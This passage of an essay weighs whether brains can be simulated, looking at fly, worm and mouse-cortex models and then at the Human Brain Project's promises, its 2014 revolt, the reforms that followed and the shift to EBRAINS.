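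The details are still uncertain. A second group, which traced connections and studied headless flies, found a five-neuron circuit that includes only one of the three neurons. The simulated circuit also does not coordinate the left and right legs.

Other fly projects have shown less than their publicity suggests. In early 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. The company connected the brain to the body using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error until it performs a task.

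Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, who led the walking study with Tuthill, posted a paper in which her team used the same technique to make a fly's body walk using a worm's connectome (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). If another animal's brain can also make the fly's body walk, the walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. Shiu conceded that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". In a description reposted by Human Progress, Eon says the earlier brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This probably refers to the proboscis test, where always predicting no movement would have been 87% accurate.

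In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar problems with the demos that hobbyists made after the release of a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. One demo plays the video game Beat Saber, and its creator acknowledged that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of what the fly sees.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections, or connectome, in 1986. Nobody has yet simulated the whole worm, which suggests that a connectome is not enough. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It includes 136 of the neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and 14 kinds of ion channel. The simulated worm can sense a chemical and zigzag towards it, but the developers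 have not yet added other behaviours.

Progress has been slow partly because worm neurons are harder to model than their small number suggests. In most of them, voltage varies smoothly rather than in spikes. Seung noted that the neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every pair of matching neurons on the left and right sides of the body may need its own model. The neurons are also difficult to measure, and BAAIWorm's developers checked their simulated cells against direct electrical recordings for only five neurons.

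The wiring also doesn't reliably predict what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because some signals travel outside the synapses.

Another approach is to learn from recordings of neural activity instead of simulating individual cells. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

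The obstacles researchers have identified to simulating the worm's brain are mostly missing measurements, and smooth voltages are no harder for a computer to approximate than spikes. Nicolelis could cite the worm as evidence that even tiny brains are hard to simulate, but these points weaken that argument.

### Mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex. The simulation had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, which took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

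The simulated cortex in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* is in a resting state, so it is not simulating sight, movement or problem-solving. Arkhipov called the simulation "a technical milestone" in a news release that GeekWire (2025) quoted. The description fits, because the simulation shows that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, but not that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex.

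Checking that would require data nobody has. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 researchers had proofread the axons, or output fibres, of only about 1,700. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu and Arkhipov, consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than computing power.

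### Testing the two claims

No existing model reproduces the activity of a whole brain, so none refutes Nicolelis's claim that simulating one is impossible. The fly model does weaken the broader idea that no algorithm can describe a brain, because a short program with one adjustable number predicted a good deal of what living flies did.

Nicolelis could reply that the program only approximates a fly, but for that to be a serious objection, he would have to say which of its errors no amount of added data would fix. The known errors probably come from omissions, such as neuropeptides and background activity, that a later model could include. He could also say that his theory depends on the white matter of large brains, so a fly is too small to test it. The theory would then give no reason to think that a fly's brain is impossible to simulate, and his claim would cover fewer animals than he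 has suggested.

The method claim is easier to test, and results so far are mixed. The fly models are evidence against it at the level of synapses. Pugliese's team worked up from individual connections to an explanation of a behaviour, which is roughly what Nicolelis said could not be done. He could fairly object that the fly's nerve cord can produce walking without a brain, and that he drew his conclusions from rats, in which he found information spread across many structures. Some studies suggest that walking rhythms in mammals also come from a large network rather than one dedicated circuit.

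His scepticism about modelling the details inside each neuron looks better justified. The successful fly predictions came from models with very simple cells. The most direct comparison is from the Allen Institute, where researchers built a model of the mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. When they ran the same network with only point neurons, it produced similar patterns of firing rates. The detailed version may still be better for other questions, such as how a drug that blocks one ion channel affects the network.

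BAAIWorm's developers found that removing the branches of their simulated neurons disrupted the worm's movement, but they had tuned the network with the branches in place, so removing almost any part might have had a similar effect.

Leaving out the biology can even help in predicting what neurons will do. In 2025 another group trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could then predict how individual neurons would respond to films the mice had not yet seen, although it had no wiring diagram or ion channels. This is close to Nicolelis's own approach of recording many neurons at once, except that a digital computer made the predictions.

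## What happened to the Human Brain Project

The simulated mouse cortex of 2025 has almost ten million neurons. On 22 July 2009, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Markram had promised to simulate a human brain, which has about 86 billion. "We can do it within 10 years", he told the audience, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), and he offered to send a hologram to talk to them if he succeeded. He also suggested that a simulated brain would help researchers discover drugs and replace some animal experiments, according to Stefan Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* in Scientific American.

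Markram missed his deadline, as he would have done even if a simulated brain were possible but a century away.

### The Bern meeting and the award

In December 2009 the European Union announced that it would put about €1 billion into each of two ten-year "flagship" projects. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that Markram had sat on the advisory group that endorsed the scheme. Markram soon organised his own entry, which was one of six finalists when he defended it before the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern on 20 January 2012.

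Markram argued that neuroscientists were publishing 60,000 papers a year, each about one small part of the brain, with no plan for fitting them together. He proposed combining all the data in a single model. The modellers would start with ion channels, get each level working before moving up to the next, and fill gaps with educated guesses until they had experimental data. He said that if they simplified the neurons instead, they could never be sure that the model's behaviour had anything to do with a real brain's. He estimated that the full model would need a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, and expected such machines by the 2020s. They arrived in 2022, so computing speed was not his main misjudgment.

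The audience was hostile, and one neuroscientist said, "It's crap." Many argued that such a detailed model might be no easier to understand than the brain itself, which is close to Nicolelis's method claim. Kevan Martin, who co-directed the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, pointed out that Blue Brain's piece of cortex had no input from sense organs and no output to other regions. He could not imagine anyone collecting that much detail for more than a few regions of the rodent brain within a decade. His forecast was good; Blue Brain's largest models, released twelve years later, covered two regions of the rat brain.

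Martin's co-director, Rodney Douglas, in whose laboratory Markram had started out, asked whether Europe should spend €1 billion on one man's quest. He thought so little was known that the field needed many people with different ideas. These objections concern usefulness, data and funding, and would make sense even to someone who was sure that brains are computable.

The HBP won anyway in January 2013. According to Theil, the European Commission relied on a secret jury of 25 experts. At least one was a neuroscientist, but the others came from different fields.

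The €1 billion was never all going to come from the Commission. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explain that the Commission would pay about €430 million for a core programme. Most of the rest depended on scientists who wanted to join the project and could raise money from national agencies and other funders. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which reprints Miryam Naddaf's 2023 assessment for *Nature*, gives the sums that arrived:

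| | Planned | Received by 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | about €430 million | €406 million |
| Other sources | about €570 million | about €201 million |
| Total | about €1 billion | €607 million |

The EU therefore paid nearly what it had planned, and most of the shortfall was in the partners' contributions. The official assessment, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. This is probably a mistake, because the project's own closing booklet, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partners' contributions in that total.

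### The revolt of 2014

The project began work in October 2013 under three executives, Markram, Karlheinz Meier and Richard Frackowiak. Within months they decided to remove cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce perception, thought and behaviour, from the core programme. Alain Destexhe, a founding member of the HBP, hosted the meeting in Paris in March 2014 where the vote took place. He writes in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that most of the project's neuroscientists wanted to keep the cognitive work, but that the three executives forced the decision through, for reasons he still found obscure seven years later.

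Eighteen laboratories left the project. According to Frégnac and Laurent, the new plan also ended research on non-human primates and reduced the project's neuroscience mainly to simulations and a huge infrastructure for processing mostly existing data.

On 7 July 2014 a group of neuroscientists wrote in an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) that the HBP was "not on course". They asked for an independent panel to review its science and management in public, with the power to make binding recommendations about the whole project and each of its parts. They wanted some of the panel's members to stay on as an outside steering committee. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly, mainly through grants to individual researchers. Otherwise they would not apply for the HBP's partnering projects,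 the part of the programme that depended on outside money.

The letter had 156 signatures when its organisers sent it. Three days later the news service Science|Business counted over 500 (*Brainstorm*, 2014), and the total eventually passed 800. Nicolelis is not among the first 610 signatories, whose names a blog reprinted on 14 July along with Marcus's article *The Trouble With Brain Science* (2014). He could have signed later, but nothing suggests that he did.

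The word "simulation" does not appear in the letter. The signatories complained about a narrow approach, poor management and the loss of the cognitive laboratories, so even if Nicolelis had signed, his signature would not show whether he and the others agreed about computability.

Some signatories did attack the simulation in interviews. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, told The Guardian that building the capacity for a larger simulation of the human brain was "radically premature" (quoted by Eck in *Scientists Say European Human Brain Project is Doomed to Failure*). He predicted that the project "can't but fail from a scientific perspective". He explained in another interview, quoted by Grant in *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*, that he thought it was crazy to suppose neuroscientists knew enough about the brain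 to know what to simulate. Haim Sompolinsky, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Hebrew University, called the ten-year goal "fantasy".

Dayan and Sompolinsky's position is quite different from Nicolelis's, though they sound as dismissive. A goal that is premature now, or a fantasy on a ten-year schedule, may still be reasonable later. Both men also build mathematical models of the brain for a living, so they probably don't share Nicolelis's view that no algorithm could describe it.

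Frégnac and Laurent were more specific about what was missing. Nobody had a detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas. Neuroscientists had no common format for combining data collected under different conditions. Most importantly, in their view, the HBP had no biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They thought simulations were essential to modern science but did not produce understanding by themselves. More measurements would fix the first problem, and the fly models described earlier show how much a wiring map can help. The lack of hypotheses is harder to fix with data. On this point they are closer to Nicolelis, who wanted the American BRAIN Initiative to put questions ahead of technology.

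Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, draws a milder conclusion than Nicolelis from the same fact about evolution. He writes that living things are full of unpredictable complexity because they are products of historical accidents. He concludes that neuroscientists can't expect a neat set of equations like those of physics, and should look for a bridge between the activity of neurons and the elements of thought. He also writes that no neuroscientist doubts that a faithful simulation would eventually be tremendously useful, though Nicolelis presumably does doubt it.

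According to Theil, mainstream critics also argued that even if Markram could rebuild a brain in such detail, it would reveal nothing about cognition, memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. Nicolelis agrees that the details will not explain the whole, but he could not accept the analogy because he denies that a brain has software separate from its hardware. If he is right about that, the critics need another reason for their conclusion.

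### The case for the defence

According to Grant, Markram told the BBC that the opposition was "premature" and said that the signatories were reluctant to accept a new way of doing neuroscience. This doesn't answer the complaint about management, which came partly from people who had joined the project and wanted it to work.

Destexhe makes a better case, arguing that the media wrongly described the HBP as an attempt to simulate the whole human brain cell by cell. The ten-year plan did include such a simulation, but he estimates that it took up perhaps 10% of the budget and effort. The rest went to simpler models, brain atlases, databases, medical informatics, robotics and, above all, new kinds of computer. He thinks critics who ignored this work were acting out of ego or personal conflicts with Markram.

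Destexhe received HBP funding, and he is unfair about the motives of the people who wrote the letter. They objected to the same cut in cognitive neuroscience that he deplores. He also understates the importance of the simulation, which may have been a tenth of the work but made up most of the case for funding the project. The original proposal's final aim was "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as Pipa and colleagues quote it, and the project's leader had been promising a simulated brain since 2009. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who had no part in the project, told Naddaf that it might not have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

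Still, if Destexhe's estimate is roughly right, the HBP was never a billion-euro test of whether anyone can simulate a human brain from its cells, which matters a great deal for Nicolelis's argument. A tenth of the planned budget is about €100 million over ten years.

Destexhe also defends building models up from the brain's parts, an approach Nicolelis says cannot explain the whole. Physicists explain why matter is solid, liquid or gas from the way molecules interact, and neuroscientists have explained some brain states, illusions and decisions from interactions between simplified neurons. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can trace a path from the parts to the whole. But physicists ignore most of the detail in each molecule, and the neuron models are simplified too, so his argument supports modelling networks more than it supports Markram's plan to start with every ion channel.

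### From a simulated brain to EBRAINS

The HBP's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists in the autumn of 2014. On 26 February 2015 the board voted to disband the three-man executive, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and a larger board took over. The mediators published their 53-page report in March. Theil writes that all but two of them agreed with the critics almost point by point.

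The mediators found that Markram and two other scientists had controlled the board that distributed the money, and that some of it went to their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to. The mediators told the HBP to choose a few achievable goals and bring back cognitive neuroscience. They also wanted it to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). They recommended developing complementary models at several scales, which suggests they did not consider the project's central idea impossible.

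Grant reports in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that the Commission's own reviewers also asked for changes in management. The Human Brain Project (2015) nevertheless described their review as positive in a presentation to funders that September.

The HBP restored cognitive neuroscience and separated from Blue Brain, where Markram continued his work. According to Destexhe, the project also abandoned the goal of simulating a human brain at the level of cells. HBP researchers went on to simulate whole brains much more coarsely, with equations for the average activity of the neurons in each small region, and some of these models run on a laptop.

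The best-known application is in epilepsy. Researchers combine a patient's brain scans with a coarse model, then simulate seizures to estimate where they start, so that surgeons know what to remove. The EPINOV trial, which began in 2019, recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals to test whether this makes surgery more successful. The results were not yet available when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024. Success would show that a program can capture something medically important about one person's brain, but it would not refute the impossibility claim, because a model of regional averages leaves out almost everything that individual neurons do.

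The HBP's other main products were maps and tools. Its atlas combines maps of about 200 brain structures from post-mortem brains and shows how much these structures vary between people. Researchers used it to identify six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. They also mapped part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in a model with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. All of this is available through EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists can find data, run simulations and use supercomputers.

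The project also supported two computers that imitate networks of neurons in their hardware. They address the slowness of simulations on supercomputers, which Pipa and colleagues note typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of cells. At five minutes per second, simulating one day of brain activity would take 300 days, which is too slow for studying how a brain learns or develops. BrainScaleS, one of the two machines, runs about 10,000 times faster than biology and would simulate a day in nine seconds, though only for far smaller networks.

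BrainScaleS also uses analog chips, so Nicolelis's argument about Turing machines doesn't apply to it. BrainScaleS belonged to the area of technology that Destexhe says received the largest share of the HBP's budget.

When the project ended in September 2023, it had produced more than 3,000 publications but no simulated human brain. Yves Frégnac, who had stayed in the HBP despite his criticism, told Naddaf, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who had left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work.

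Pipa and colleagues are much more positive. They call the results impressive and single out the atlas, the epilepsy work and the new computers. The Commission published their assessment, but Gordon Pipa had signed the 2014 letter, so the panel was not made up only of the project's supporters. The panel also found that the early work on cognition "rarely went beyond the 'state-of-the-art'", that some studies had no clear connection with the rest of the project, and that linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour was still at an early stage. Markram had promised that link in Bern, and its absence fits Nicolelis's claim about method.

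The EBRAINS platform narrowly outlived the project. The Commission rejected an application for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the call in June, and granted that sum in January 2024 to keep the platform developing until 2026. The new project's full title on CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0* page describes it as a research infrastructure "to Advance Neuroscience and Brain Health", and simulating a human brain is no longer the selling point.

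### Explanations for the failure

Theil puts most of the blame on the Commission. Its officials wanted Europe's computing industry to catch up with America's, and Markram offered them something like a moon shot. Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director, told Theil that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Scientists and politicians then had strong reasons to exaggerate, and the Commission did not insist on the usual checks on who controlled the money.

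Poor management explains the revolt better than it explains the failure to simulate a human brain. The other flagship, which develops uses for graphene, came out of the same competition and caused little controversy. Theil notes that its leaders shared power more widely, but also that they worked with a known material and did not have to fill vast gaps in basic knowledge. A better-run HBP would probably have kept its cognitive scientists, but it would still have lacked a map of the human brain's connections.

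Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, blames an "economy of promises", in which people justify a project by its promised results as if these were guaranteed. Ten years is short enough for funders to expect to see the result, and if it doesn't come, the project's leaders can say they needed more time or money. By then the funders have spent so much that they also want to call the project a success. Frégnac compares Markram's deadline with Kurzweil's forecast of the Singularity, which Nicolelis attacked in Boston, so the two critics distrust the same kind of prophecy. But people can oversell a project just as easily when its goal is achievable.

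In remarks that Frégnac quotes, Markram said that if the simulation failed, the attempt would at least show that the model's ingredients were insufficient. Nicolelis would say that no digital computer can supply the missing ingredient. The HBP could not test this claim because it gave up on simulating the brain's cells long before it had a nearly complete model.
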